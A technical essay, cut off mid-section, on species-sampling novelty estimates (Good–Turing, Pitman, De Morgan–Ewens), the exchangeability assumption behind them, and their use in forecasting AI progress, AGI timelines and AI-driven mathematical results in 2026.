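# Exchangeability and Novelty Estimates When AI Progress Accelerates or Changes Regime

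## How novelty estimates work and where exchangeability enters

Species-sampling models are probability models for observations that fall into kinds when nobody has a complete list of the kinds in advance. They are best known for estimating the novelty probability, or the chance that the next observation will belong to a kind not yet in the record. The problem comes from ecology, where a survey of a forest usually misses some of its species. Statisticians have since applied the same methods to vocabulary, gene sequencing and software bugs. More recently, researchers have used them to study artificial intelligence, where many of the events people most want to forecast have no precedent.

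Every species-sampling model assumes exchangeability, which means that every reordering of a sequence of observations has the same probability. So the order of past observations carries no information about what will happen next. This assumption is easier to accept for beetles in a trap than for a technology whose pace may be changing.

### A chance for something nobody has thought of

Zabell (1992), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, introduces the sampling of species problem with a traveller in unfamiliar terrain who expects to see black crows and comes across a giant panda. On the usual Bayesian account, a reasoner gives every possible outcome a probability beforehand and revises those probabilities as evidence comes in. Someone who has never heard of pandas cannot do this for pandas. Zabell distinguishes this from observing an event that one had given probability zero, because the traveller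 had no earlier belief about pandas at all. The traveller can still use the animals seen so far to judge whether the next will be a new species, which is likely if nearly every animal has been of a different species and unlikely if the same three species keep turning up.

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares technological invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are white, representing beneficial inventions. Some are grey, and there may be a black one, representing a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. If history is a series of such draws, past draws should be evidence about the next one.

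Several writers have tried to estimate probabilities from this picture, mostly with Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event that has occurred s times in n trials a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) on the next trial. A forum post, *A toy model for technological existential risk*, applies the rule to Bostrom's urn with no black ball drawn so far. Its estimate of the probability of extinction in the next century ranges from 1% to 90%, depending on what counts as a draw. Another post, *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, applies the rule to the 66 years in which people had tried and failed to build artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities) and gets a 1/68 probability of success in the following year. Laplace's rule puts the chance of success at 50% before any trial has taken place. A forecast published by the grant-maker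 Open Philanthropy rejects this starting probability as implausibly high and blames it for inflated estimates.

These calculations all concern an event that somebody has already named, but a species-sampling model doesn't require this, so it appeals to people worried about events they haven't thought of. The closest match so far is the testing of AI systems before release. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who runs a system on one task after another and must decide when to stop. The developer can fix or plan for the failures already found, but the next session may still bring a new kind of failure. The paper constructs an upper bound on the probability of this that stays valid however often the developer checks it. On records of real coding agents at work, the bound was tighter than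 simple bounds based on older estimates. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) uses related statistics to measure how much of a machine-learning system's working environment lacks enough supporting data.

In the basic setting of Li and colleagues, the tester draws the inputs independently from a fixed distribution. This makes the sessions exchangeable, meaning that their order is uninformative. The developments of a research field are not drawn at random from a fixed stock, so a forecaster who applies the same formulas to the history of AI has to argue that exchangeability holds.

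### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

Three observations, two of kind A and one of kind B, can arrive as AAB, ABA or BAA. Exchangeability requires these three sequences to be equally probable. In general, any two sequences with the same number of observations of each kind must have the same probability.

Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, stress that exchangeability is a claim about someone's information, not about a physical mechanism. Their example is an urn that holds an unknown mix of balls in two colours. The mix is fixed and was not chosen at random, but the observer judges that the order of the draws is uninformative. Exchangeability also differs from independence. An observer who treated the draws as independent would not change the forecast for the next draw even after a hundred white balls in a row,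 whereas one who treats them as exchangeable can learn from the counts.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved what such sequences must look like. Let the observations fall into t known kinds, let the sequence be one that could continue forever, and let n₁, …, nₜ be the counts after N observations. Then

$$P(X_1=e_1,\dots,X_N=e_N)=\int p_1^{n_1}p_2^{n_2}\cdots p_t^{n_t}\,d\mu(p_1,\dots,p_t).$$

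Here p₁, …, pₜ are the long-run frequencies of the kinds, and μ is a probability distribution over what those frequencies might be. An exchangeable sequence behaves exactly as if someone had first picked a set of frequencies at random from μ and then drawn every observation independently with those frequencies. The right-hand side depends on the counts but not on the order of the observations.

An exchangeable model also contains only one set of frequencies, for the past and the future alike. A forecaster can be as unsure as she likes about what those frequencies are, but the model assumes they don't change over time. Applied to AI, it treats the developments of 2016 and those of 2026 as draws from the same distribution. Weaker symmetry assumptions relax this, and a forecaster can test a record for signs that order matters, but the standard novelty estimates assume full exchangeability.

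### From sequences to partitions

De Finetti's formula still needs a list of the t kinds, which the traveller lacks. Zabell, building on the work of the mathematician J. F. C. Kingman, avoids this problem by dropping the names. When a species is new, the traveller can note only that it differs from everything before it. When it returns, she can note that it matches what she saw at, say, times 2 and 5. Her notes form a partition of the observation times, which divides 1, 2, …, N into one group for each kind. In Zabell's example, the sequence 5, 2, 6, 1, 2, 3, 5, 1, 1, 2 gives the groups {1, 7}, {2, 5, 10}, {3}, {4, 8, 9} and {6}. Relabelling the species does not change the groups.

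The traveller can have beliefs about partitions before she can name any species, for instance that a few groups will probably be large and many small. Her beliefs form an exchangeable random partition if any two partitions with the same group sizes have the same probability. The probability of a partition then depends only on how many groups have one member, how many have two, and so on.

As an example, an invented record contains 30 observations of AI developments, which fall into 10 kinds with counts 8, 6, 4, 3, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Four kinds are singletons, which appear exactly once. One kind appears twice, two appear three times, and one each appears four, six and eight times. For someone whose beliefs about the partition are exchangeable, this tally contains all the relevant information in the record.

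In 1978 Kingman proved the counterpart of de Finetti's theorem: every exchangeable random partition is a mixture of paintbox processes. To run a paintbox process, fix a list of frequencies p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ p₃ ≥ … whose sum is at most 1, and call the shortfall p₀. Then paint each observation independently. With probability p₁ it gets colour 1, with probability p₂ colour 2, and so on; with probability p₀ it gets a colour that no other observation will ever share. Observations of the same colour form a group. The theorem reads

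$$\Pi(A)=\int \Pi_p(A)\,d\mu(p),$$

where Π(A) is the probability that the partition belongs to some set A, Πₚ(A) is the same probability for the paintbox with frequency list p, and μ spreads belief over the possible lists.

The shortfall p₀ is easy to overlook. Zabell reports that Kingman was puzzled to find that mixtures of ordinary frequency lists, which add up to 1, produced many exchangeable partitions but not all. The explanation is that a new kind in an infinite exchangeable sequence either never appears again or appears infinitely often. The singletons in a finite record may include rare kinds that will appear again and one-offs that will not, and the record gives no way to tell them apart.

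The novelty probability is p₀ plus the frequencies of all the kinds not yet seen, a sum that statisticians call the missing mass. A forecaster does not know these frequencies, so she needs a rule for estimating the missing mass from the counts.

### Three rules and one record

The English mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed the oldest such rule in 1838. Laplace had already given a rule for when t kinds are known beforehand, in which a kind seen nⱼ times in N trials has probability (nⱼ + 1)/(N + t). De Morgan added one more category, for "sorts not yet come out", which raised the denominator to N + t + 1. Zabell shows that an urn generates these probabilities. If no kinds are known at the start, the urn holds only a black ball, of weight θ. Each ball's chance of being drawn is proportional to its weight. A coloured ball is put back with another ball of the same colour and weight 1. The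 black ball is put back with a ball of a new colour, also of weight 1. After n draws the coloured balls weigh n in total, so the next draw brings a new colour with probability θ/(θ + n).

Kingman derived the rule from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, the textbook way to express equal ignorance about t kinds. He let t grow without limit while shrinking the weight on each kind in proportion, and the limit gives exactly this rule. It is called the De Morgan–Ewens rule because the probabilities it assigns to whole tallies of counts follow a formula that the geneticist Warren Ewens had found in 1972.

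The probabilist Jim Pitman's two-parameter rule adds a discount σ, at least 0 and less than 1. Each time the black ball is drawn, its weight grows by σ and the new colour starts with weight 1 − σ. After n draws have produced k kinds, the black weight is θ + σk and the novelty probability is (θ + σk)/(θ + n). Balocchi, Favaro and Naulet (2022) explain in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems* that a larger σ gives the frequency list a heavier tail, with more of the total probability on rare kinds. At σ = 0 the rule reduces to the De Morgan–Ewens rule.

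Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed another estimate during their wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park, and Good published it in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of singletons divided by n, with no parameters to set. *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* gives its main condition as a random sample from an infinite population.

For the invented record, n = 30, k = 10 and there are four singletons.

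| Rule | Novelty probability | Depends on | Value for the invented record |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Morgan–Ewens, θ = 1 | θ/(θ + n) | n | 1/31 ≈ 0.032 |
| Pitman, θ = 1, σ = 0.5 | (θ + σk)/(θ + n) | n and k | 6/31 ≈ 0.194 |
| Good–Turing | singletons/n | n and the singletons | 4/30 ≈ 0.133 |

The largest answer is six times the smallest. All three rules assume exchangeability, so the spread must come from somewhere else.

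With θ fixed, the De Morgan–Ewens rule gives the same novelty probability for 30 observations of a single kind as for 30 observations of 30 different kinds, because it uses only the number of observations, n. Balocchi and colleagues review theorems showing that De Morgan–Ewens is the only species-sampling model in which the novelty probability depends on n alone, and that Pitman's is the only one in which it depends on n and the number of kinds seen, k, while the probability of each known kind depends on n and that kind's own count. Zabell argues for using more of the data, citing Turing's observation that the number of kinds seen once, twice and so on carries information about the frequencies, even for someone with no opinion about any particular kind. Zabell makes this argument against an older rule that ignores those numbers, but it applies equally to De Morgan–Ewens with a fixed θ.

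Much of the remaining spread comes from the parameters, which can be checked against the invented record. Under the De Morgan–Ewens rule with θ = 1, the expected number of kinds in 30 observations is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/30, or about 4. The invented record has 10. With θ = 5, the expected number is about 10.2, the observed counts are about 210 times as probable as with θ = 1, and the novelty probability rises to 5/35, or 0.143, which is close to the Good–Turing estimate. Under Pitman's rule with θ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the expected number is also about 10, and the counts are about 44 times as probable as under De Morgan–Ewens with θ = 1. So the figure of 0.032 is due in large part to a poorly chosen θ. The gap between 0.143 and 0.194 is harder to resolve, because both settings fit the number of kinds but imply different numbers of rare kinds still to come.

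Balocchi and colleagues show that, when the model is correct, the estimate of σ converges to the true value as the record grows, but the estimate of θ does not. This hardly matters in a long record, where n is much larger than θ, but it does matter at n = 30.

Favaro, Nipoti and Teh (2014), in *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics*, prove that Pitman's rule and the Good–Turing estimate converge in large samples if Pitman's model is right, because the number of singletons then approaches σk. In the invented record, σk is 5 and there are 4 singletons, so the two estimates are fairly close even in a sample this small. With σ = 0.4 and θ = 0, Pitman's rule gives exactly 4/30, the same as the Good–Turing estimate.

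Good–Turing has no parameters, but it still depends on assumptions about the tail. Its estimate is zero for any record without singletons, however short. Mossel and Ohannessian show in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that no estimator's ratio to the true missing mass approaches 1 as data accumulate for every underlying distribution. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) concludes from this that Good–Turing is reliable in this sense only under restrictions on the distribution. Any reliable estimate therefore needs an assumption about rare kinds, and the three rules make different ones.

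### The step where Good–Turing uses exchangeability

The argument behind the Good–Turing estimate is short enough to give in full. Imagine n + 1 observations, the last of which has not yet arrived. That last observation will be new exactly when its kind appears once among the n + 1, which makes it a singleton of the enlarged record. Exchangeability enters at this point and nowhere else: since all reorderings are equally probable, the observation in last place is as likely to be a singleton as the one in first place, or in any other. There are n + 1 such chances, all equal, and they add up to the expected number of singletons. Each of them is therefore that number divided by n + 1:

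$$P(X_{n+1}\text{ is new})=\frac{E[\text{number of singletons among } n+1 \text{ observations}]}{n+1}.$$

*Forking* (2026), a paper on sudden overfitting, gives the identity for independent draws. The argument above needs only exchangeability, and it also works for finite sequences, unlike de Finetti's theorem, which requires an infinite one.

The identity is exact, but it requires the number of singletons among n + 1 observations, and only n are available. Good therefore used the singletons among those n observations and divided by n. *Forking* notes that this ratio equals, on average, the novelty probability after n − 1 observations, not n. For the invented record, 4/30 is strictly an estimate of how likely novelty was just before the thirtieth observation. The lag is harmless at that size, but at n = 1 the estimate is absurd because the only observation is always a singleton, which makes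 the ratio always 1.

The identity also helps explain why the estimates in the table differ. Before any data, De Morgan–Ewens with θ = 1 implies exactly one singleton, on average, among 31 observations, and Pitman's rule with θ = 1 and σ = 0.5 implies about six. Good–Turing uses the four singletons actually observed. The numerators 1, 6 and 4 are in effect three estimates of the expected number of singletons. Cerquetti (2019), in *Exact Good-Turing characterization of the two-parameter Poisson-Dirichlet superpopulation model*, proves that if the frequencies come from Pitman's model, Pitman's rule and Good's exact formula agree at every sample size.

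We can reach the same estimate by removing each of the 30 observations in turn and checking whether its kind still occurs among the other 29. In the invented record, the kind is missing 4 times, which gives an estimate of 4/30. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (2026) confirms that this leave-one-out procedure gives exactly the Good–Turing estimate, and *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) derives a general version of it, using independence to justify the step. The procedure treats each past observation as a stand-in for the next one, which is sound only if the next one is like the past ones.

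When the observations are not exchangeable, a longer record may not fix the estimate. *Just Wing It* (2024) examines observations from a "sticky" Markov chain, in which each state depends on the one before and tends to repeat it. If the chain spreads its time evenly over a large number of states in the long run, the Good–Turing estimate of the probability on unseen states has a bias that never goes away. Most visited states appear several times in a row, so singletons (states seen exactly once) are scarce even while most states remain unvisited. The bias in that example comes from dependence between neighbouring observations. A change of pace would break the argument at the same step, because the last place in the sequence would differ from the others simply by being the latest.

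### What the counts leave out

Very different histories can produce the same counts. In the invented record, the first ten observations could have been of ten different kinds and the other twenty all repeats. Or the six recurring kinds could have filled the first 26 places, with the four singletons arriving one after another at the end. Anyone watching the second history would suspect that something had changed, but the three rules give 0.032, 0.194 and 0.133 in both cases.

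All the rules except De Morgan–Ewens, with its fixed θ, respond to new kinds. If the thirty-first observation of the invented record were new, Pitman's estimate would rise from 0.194 to 0.203 and the Good–Turing estimate from 0.133 to 0.161. But a new kind counts the same whether it first appeared recently or at the start, so none of the estimates can reflect that new kinds have lately been arriving faster.

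Using a different function of the counts would not help, because it would also give both histories the same estimate. It might also be inconsistent with exchangeability. *Defining Predictive Probability Functions for Species Sampling Models* (Lee, Quintana and colleagues, 2013) points out that most possible rules for predicting from counts do not yield an exchangeable sequence. One of its examples gives a kind seen nⱼ times a weight of nⱼ² + 1. If a new kind has weight 1, then after a first A, the order A, B, A has probability 1/3 × 2/5, or 2/15, while A, A, B has probability 2/3 × 1/6, or 1/9. The counts are identical but the probabilities differ, so a forecaster who adopted this rule would give up exchangeability, perhaps without noticing.

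Exchangeability also implies that the chance of seeing something new cannot rise from one observation to the next. Observation n + 2 is new only if it differs in kind from all n + 1 earlier observations, including the first n. Under exchangeability, it is exactly as likely as observation n + 1 to differ from all of the first n, so it cannot be more likely to be new. Li and colleagues prove a stronger version for their tests, where the inputs come from a fixed distribution. They show that the probability of an unseen failure never rises as testing continues, and that it falls towards zero if the possible outputs are countable.

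This is good news for a tester. For a forecaster of AI developments, it means the model rules out a rise in the underlying chance of novelty per observation before the forecaster looks at any dates. The rate of novelty per year can still rise, because observations may come faster, and how quickly they come depends on what the forecaster counts as one observation.

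## Choosing what counts as one observation

A forecaster studying the history of AI can treat each month, model release, paper, attempt at a problem, year of one researcher's work or fixed increase in computing power ("compute") as one observation. Exchangeability is a claim about the order of whichever units the forecaster chooses. Acceleration can badly violate it when the unit is a month but leave it intact when the unit is a paper or an attempt, so the forecaster has to choose the unit before asking whether the assumption holds.

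### Faster by the calendar, unchanged per observation

Suppose the 30 observations in the invented record arrived at ten a year. Then 20 more arrive in the fourth year, 40 in the fifth and 80 in the sixth, all drawn from the same unknown frequencies as before. Pitman's rule with θ = 1 and σ = 0.5 gives a novelty probability of 0.194 at the start of the fourth year. The expected number of new kinds in each later year is the sum of the novelty probabilities for that year's observations.

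| Year | New kinds expected at ten observations a year | Observations at the doubling pace | New kinds expected at the doubling pace | Expected novelty probability at year's end, doubling pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.8 | 20 | 3.4 | 0.151 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 40 | 5.2 | 0.113 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 80 | 7.7 | 0.083 |

On a chart of new kinds per year, the doubling history looks like a break with the past, because the number of new kinds grows by about half each year. Plotted per observation, the novelty probability falls along the same path it would have followed without the doubling, but 140 observations now take three years instead of fourteen. Anyone who numbers the observations and ignores the dates can still assume exchangeability.

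When observations speed up, the effect on the number of new kinds found each year depends on how many rare kinds there are. If observations double every year, the yearly number of new kinds under Pitman's rule eventually grows by a factor of 2^σ each year, or about 1.4 here. The De Morgan–Ewens rule with θ = 5 fits the number of kinds in the invented record about equally well, but under it the yearly number levels off near 5 × ln 2, or about 3.5, even though observations keep doubling.

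A month can also count as one observation, which records only whether the month brought a new kind of development. If each development has a 10% chance of being new, a month with five developments has a 41% chance of bringing at least one new kind. With ten developments the chance is 65%, and with twenty it is 88%. Months are exchangeable only if they all have the same chance beforehand, so these months are not exchangeable even though the developments are.

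Counting each development as one observation works only if the extra developments resemble the old ones. They do if the number doubles because twice as many laboratories run the same sorts of experiment. If it doubles because a new method lets people work on problems they couldn't work on before, the frequencies of different kinds of development have changed, and no choice of unit corrects for that. Anyone who needs a forecast by date must also predict how many developments will occur by then. For the invented record, Pitman's rule gives an 85% chance of at least one new kind in the next ten developments and a 96% chance in the next twenty.

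Releases and papers are easy to distort as units, because a company decides how to divide its progress into releases and authors can split one result into several papers. An attempt at a problem is the closest thing to a draw from an urn, but hardly anyone records failed attempts. Researcher-years and compute measure research effort, so using them also requires assuming that equal amounts of effort are equally likely to produce a new result.

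### Years, researchers and compute as trials

Davidson's (2021) *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, the Open Philanthropy forecast that rejected Laplace's 50% starting probability, is also the most thoroughly worked example of choosing a unit of observation. It estimates how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI) is to arrive by 2036, given only the effort spent since the field's founding in 1956 and the fact that nobody has succeeded. Its definition of AGI also requires that the system cost no more than a human doing the same work.

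Davidson models research as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of success. In the terms of de Finetti's theorem, this is an exchangeable sequence with two kinds, success and failure. With a year as the trial and 64 failures so far, Laplace's rule gives about 20% for the 16 years to 2036. Davidson replaces Laplace's starting probability with a smaller one, chosen by looking at comparable technologies. If it is 1/X, then on his preferred setting the next trial after n failures succeeds with probability 1/(X + n). For X = 300, the chance of success by 2036 is

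$$1-\frac{363}{364}\times\frac{364}{365}\times\cdots\times\frac{378}{379}=\frac{16}{379}\approx 4.2\%.$$

Dividing the years into months barely changes the estimate, provided the starting probability shrinks to match. With a starting probability of 1/3,600 per month and 768 failed months, the estimate is again 4.2%. A unit that speeds up relative to the calendar does change it. Davidson's two alternatives are a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far and a 1% increase in the compute used for the largest AI system. A doubling of compute amounts to about 70 trials, whether it takes ten years or six months. Davidson expected both quantities to grow quickly, which puts more trials in the years before 2036 and raises the estimates.

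| One trial is | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| A 1% rise in total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| A 1% rise in the largest system's compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

For his overall central estimate, Davidson initially assigns a 30% weight to each unit and 10% to AGI being impossible. This gives 8%, and other inputs he finds plausible give results from 1% to 18%.

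Research doesn't much resemble a series of identical trials, because later work builds on earlier work. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a summary of the framework, lists the constant chance of success among the framework's main weaknesses. It notes that if the effort were taken to have started in antiquity, an ancient year would count as much as a modern one. Davidson handles that case by weighting each year by population or economic growth, which in effect changes the unit again.

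Davidson's general reply is that one need not believe in trials to use the framework. It produces a probability distribution over the total effort needed to build AGI, and he argues that one can adopt this distribution directly. He says a different family of distributions would give similar answers, because the answers depend mostly on the inputs. He also tries models in which AGI requires several separate achievements. These lower the probability in the early decades but leave the 2036 figure much the same.

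That seems a fair defence for the date of a single event. It helps less with novelty estimates, which rely on the symmetry between observations to turn counts of many kinds into a forecast. Davidson's record is also unusual because its 64 failures can be arranged in only one way, so no pattern in them could show that order matters. The choice between years, researchers and compute therefore has to rest on judgement, whereas a forecaster with a record of several kinds can at least test that choice.

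In 2022, the objection in Epoch AI's summary was that Davidson's near-term probabilities were too high, since AI systems were nowhere near AGI. In late 2026, they look too low. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) describes the leading systems as superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems. Levent Alpöge, an employee of the AI company Anthropic, solved perhaps the most famous of these, the Riemann hypothesis, on 20 November 2026, working with the company's internal Claude models.

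The calendar version of the framework cannot account for any of this. If 2026 ends without AGI in Davidson's sense, six more failed years lower the annual probability from 1/364 to 1/370, and the chance of success by 2036 drops to 10/379, or 2.6%, mainly because fewer years remain. A year in which AI proved the Riemann hypothesis counts as one more failed trial, which slightly lowers the probability of AGI. Davidson offered his numbers as a starting point for people to update with other evidence, so the events of 2026 don't refute them, but the 8% is no longer suitable as a forecast.

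### Solved problems without a count of attempts

The same question about units arises for mathematics in 2026, where the data are much richer. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months. That is more than the total for 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

These are counts per unit of time, and by that measure the break is very large. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* collected conjectures referenced on Wikipedia and found that the time to a proof fits an exponential curve with a half-life of about 100 years, which implies a constant chance of proof per year. At that rate, 100 open problems would yield about a third of a solution every six months, and 32 is about 90 times that. The two lists contain different problems, and AI Impacts warns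 that its data are probably biased in various ways, but a gap this large makes it very hard to treat the months of 2026 as exchangeable with those of 1996.

Thirty-two solutions in six months is 16 times the old record rate, but it is weak evidence about the chance of success per attempt, because nobody knows how many attempts there were. The number of attempts has surely risen. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, describes the new way of doing research as pasting a published problem into a chatbot, adding some encouragement and waiting an hour or two. A sixteenfold increase in attempts would be enough to produce the new rate, even if each attempt were no more likely to succeed than before.

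In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". They credit the mathematician Terence Tao with the underlying complaint that people announce successes but not failures. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, presents its ten results as a selection, so they don't give a success rate.

More attempts are unlikely to be the whole explanation. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on research problems that mathematicians have already solved, set its third batch of ten in October. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra solved seven, and a system built on top of it solved nine. Each score was two higher than in the previous batch. This increase is weak evidence because each batch has only ten problems and the problems change each time, but it does concern success per attempt.

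Lists of solved problems may record a solution years after someone found it. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open questions, which Bloom collects on a website. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the site changed 111 of them from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, although mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier. A forecaster who treated the order of these changes as the order of discoveries would be measuring when the website was updated.

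### A denominator without a human baseline

In October 2026 OpenAI released a large batch of results that comes with a count of attempts. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that an unreleased model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems, or 9.3%.

The success rate depends on what counts as one result. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reports 722 manuscripts, which OpenAI grouped into 372 sets of related results. Leech and colleagues put the share of full solutions at 63% and the share that solve only special cases at 27%. If only full solutions count, the success rate is about 6%.

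The attempts are fairly uniform. Dent's (2026) *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that most of the results came from one prompt to one AI agent, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average compute at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI obtained at least one result outside its standard procedure, the model's proof that a whole strip of the plane contains no zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which is a partial step towards the Riemann hypothesis.

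The 9.3% can't be compared with a human success rate, because nobody has given mathematicians 4,000 open problems, allowed a few hours for each and recorded every failure. Mathematicians choose their own problems, may work on one for years and seldom publish failed attempts. Their past record on the same problems doesn't help either. The problems were all still open, so the human success rate on them was zero by construction. First Proof has the opposite difficulty, since humans had already solved every problem in it.

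A success rate depends on both the solver and the pool of problems. GPT-6 Astra, which solved seven of First Proof's ten problems, scored 3% on the 68 Erdős problems that Adamczewski and Bloom selected for difficulty and interest. It had $300 to spend on each Erdős problem and had to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the argument. The low score doesn't make First Proof the better test. The Erdős problems and the budget stay fixed, so later models can take the same test, and a higher score would mean a higher rate of success per attempt.

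A fixed list of open problems shrinks as they are solved, and Tao (2026) warns that people are mining the supply of good, fruitful ones in a non-renewable way. Removing solved problems need not break exchangeability, since cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable even though none is put back. But if solvers take the easiest problems first, the success rate would fall over time even if the solvers stayed the same, and it could hold steady while they improved.

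### When a solved problem is a new kind

None of these figures is a novelty probability, because each listed problem already has a name, and mathematicians have imagined its solution, often for decades.

Treating every solved problem as its own kind is awkward because problems listed separately can be closely related. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), a ranking made with language models, can rank a substantial subproblem separately from the larger problem. Seven of the 68 problems in Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. According to the paper, one new insight might settle all seven, though that would be surprising.

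Classifying solutions by method is closer to what most people mean by something new. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes one of his favourite tricks, which replaces a curved space with an object from another field, ergodic theory. He found the trick, and two papers that use it, in OpenAI's solutions to problems 207 and 335, two problems he thinks could hardly be more different. The two solutions therefore count as one method, which was already known.

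Sorting results by method takes expert judgement. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a small, overlooked change to an existing technique may solve even a famously hard problem, and that experts can need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one. Until they do, a forecaster may have to leave recent results unclassified or try more than one classification.

The Good–Turing estimate can depend on how the observations are classified. If the four singletons in the invented record are treated as variants of a single kind, the counts become 8, 6, 4, 4, 3, 3 and 2. With no singletons left, the estimate falls from 0.133 to zero. Treating each of the 30 observations as its own kind gives an estimate of 1. The forecaster should fix the categories before computing anything, and preferably before knowing which estimate each classification would give.

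### Lists that record only firsts

The easiest histories of AI to find are lists of milestones, such as the first program to beat a world champion at chess or the first to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. These lists are useless for estimating novelty because they include only the first event of each kind and leave out repeats. Every entry is a singleton, so the Good–Turing estimate for a list of n entries is n/n, or 1.

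A list of ten milestones, one for each kind in the invented record, would omit the other 20 observations and raise the estimated probability of novelty. Good–Turing gives 10/10 for the list and 4/30 for the full record. Pitman's rule with θ = 1 and σ = 0.5 gives 6/11, or 0.55, for the list and 0.194 for the full record. Fitting the parameters to the list raises the estimate further. Under the De Morgan–Ewens rule, a list with no repeats becomes more probable as θ increases, so the best-fitting θ is infinite and the novelty probability is 1, as with Good–Turing.

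That answer is correct for the next entry on a list of firsts, which will certainly be a first. We can't infer from it how likely the next AI development is to be one. A dated list can still be used to study how many firsts arrive each year, but estimating the chance that a given development is a first also requires counting the repeats. djbinder's count has the same structure, because each problem can leave the list of open problems only once.

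Omitting only some of the repeats also inflates the estimate. Suppose journalists report every new kind in the invented record but only half of the 20 repeats. The record shrinks to 20 observations and keeps its four singletons, and other kinds may become singletons if their repeats go unreported. The Good–Turing estimate is then at least 4/20, which is 50% higher than the original. News reports and company announcements probably all underreport repeats, since an event is more newsworthy the first time it happens.

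A usable record needs a rule for inclusion that doesn't depend on whether an event is new. The compiler might log every attempt in a test programme, or every result published in a fixed set of journals, and give each one a date and a kind. OpenAI's October release comes close to being such a record. Outsiders can sort the published results by method, but they know very little about the roughly 3,600 attempts that led to no published result.

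Even with such a record, one would still have to choose whether to count results or attempts. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of the 372 results each used a method found in none of the others. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next result uses a new method would be 100/372, or 27%. If all 4,000 attempts were counted, with the failures grouped as one kind, the estimated chance that the next attempt produces a result with a new method would be 100/4,000, or 2.5%. Both estimates would be legitimate, but someone who confused them would be wrong by a factor of more than ten.

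## Testing whether the order of events matters

Once a forecaster has fixed the unit of observation and the categories, she can record the data as a sequence of categories. Under exchangeability, the order of that sequence adds no information beyond the counts. Exchangeability limits what she can expect about novelty before any data arrive. She can also check the assumption afterwards, because a strongly patterned order is improbable under every exchangeable model.

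### An expected rise contradicts exchangeability

Write aₙ for the prior probability that observation n + 1 is new, meaning its probability before any data arrive. Under exchangeability, as explained earlier, aₙ never increases with n. A different proof shows that a weaker assumption is enough. If observation n + 1 is new relative to all n of its predecessors, it is also new relative to the latest n − 1 of them, so the first event can't be more probable than the second. The second event involves only observations 2 to n + 1. Shifting the sequence by one place turns it into the event that observation n is new relative to the n − 1 before it, and the shift leaves its probability unchanged. In symbols,

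$$a_n=P(X_{n+1}\notin\{X_1,\dots,X_n\})\le P(X_{n+1}\notin\{X_2,\dots,X_n\})=P(X_n\notin\{X_1,\dots,X_{n-1}\})=a_{n-1}.$$

The inequality holds for any sequence. The next step needs only stationarity, which means that joint probabilities don't change when the whole sequence is shifted in time. Every exchangeable sequence is stationary, but so are many others, including a sticky Markov chain that starts from its long-run distribution. Someone who believes in advance that the 500th development is more likely to be new than the 50th therefore can't use any stationary model, even one that allows for dependence between neighbouring observations.

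*A probabilistic view on predictive constructions for Bayesian learning* (Berti, Dreassi and colleagues, 2022) splits exchangeability into two conditions. A sequence is exchangeable exactly when it is stationary and "conditionally identically distributed", meaning that, given the observations so far, every future observation has the same distribution. The second condition alone also rules out an expected rise in novelty, because the earlier proof for exchangeable sequences used only that condition. A forecaster who expects novelty to rise therefore has to give up both conditions.

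The updated probability can still rise after a surprise. In the invented record, one new kind would raise Pitman's estimate from 0.194 to 0.203, while a repeat, which is more likely, would lower it to 0.188. The average of these two results, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.191, slightly below the present figure, so the forecaster can't expect a rise in advance.

Stationary models that aren't exchangeable are more flexible once data have arrived. Suppose a model alternates at unpredictable times between quiet stretches, when no new kinds appear, and busy ones. Before the record begins, the model predicts no rise in novelty. But someone using it in the middle of a quiet stretch would expect novelty to become more likely, because a busy stretch must come eventually.

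### Shuffling the invented record

So far, the invented record has given counts but no order. We label its kinds A to J, from most to least frequent, and suppose they arrived in the following order.

- First 20 observations: A A B A C B B D A C A B A A D C B B C D
- Last 10 observations: E E F G A H F I E J

Only four kinds appear in the first 20 observations, which include seven of the eight As. The other six kinds first appear in the last ten.

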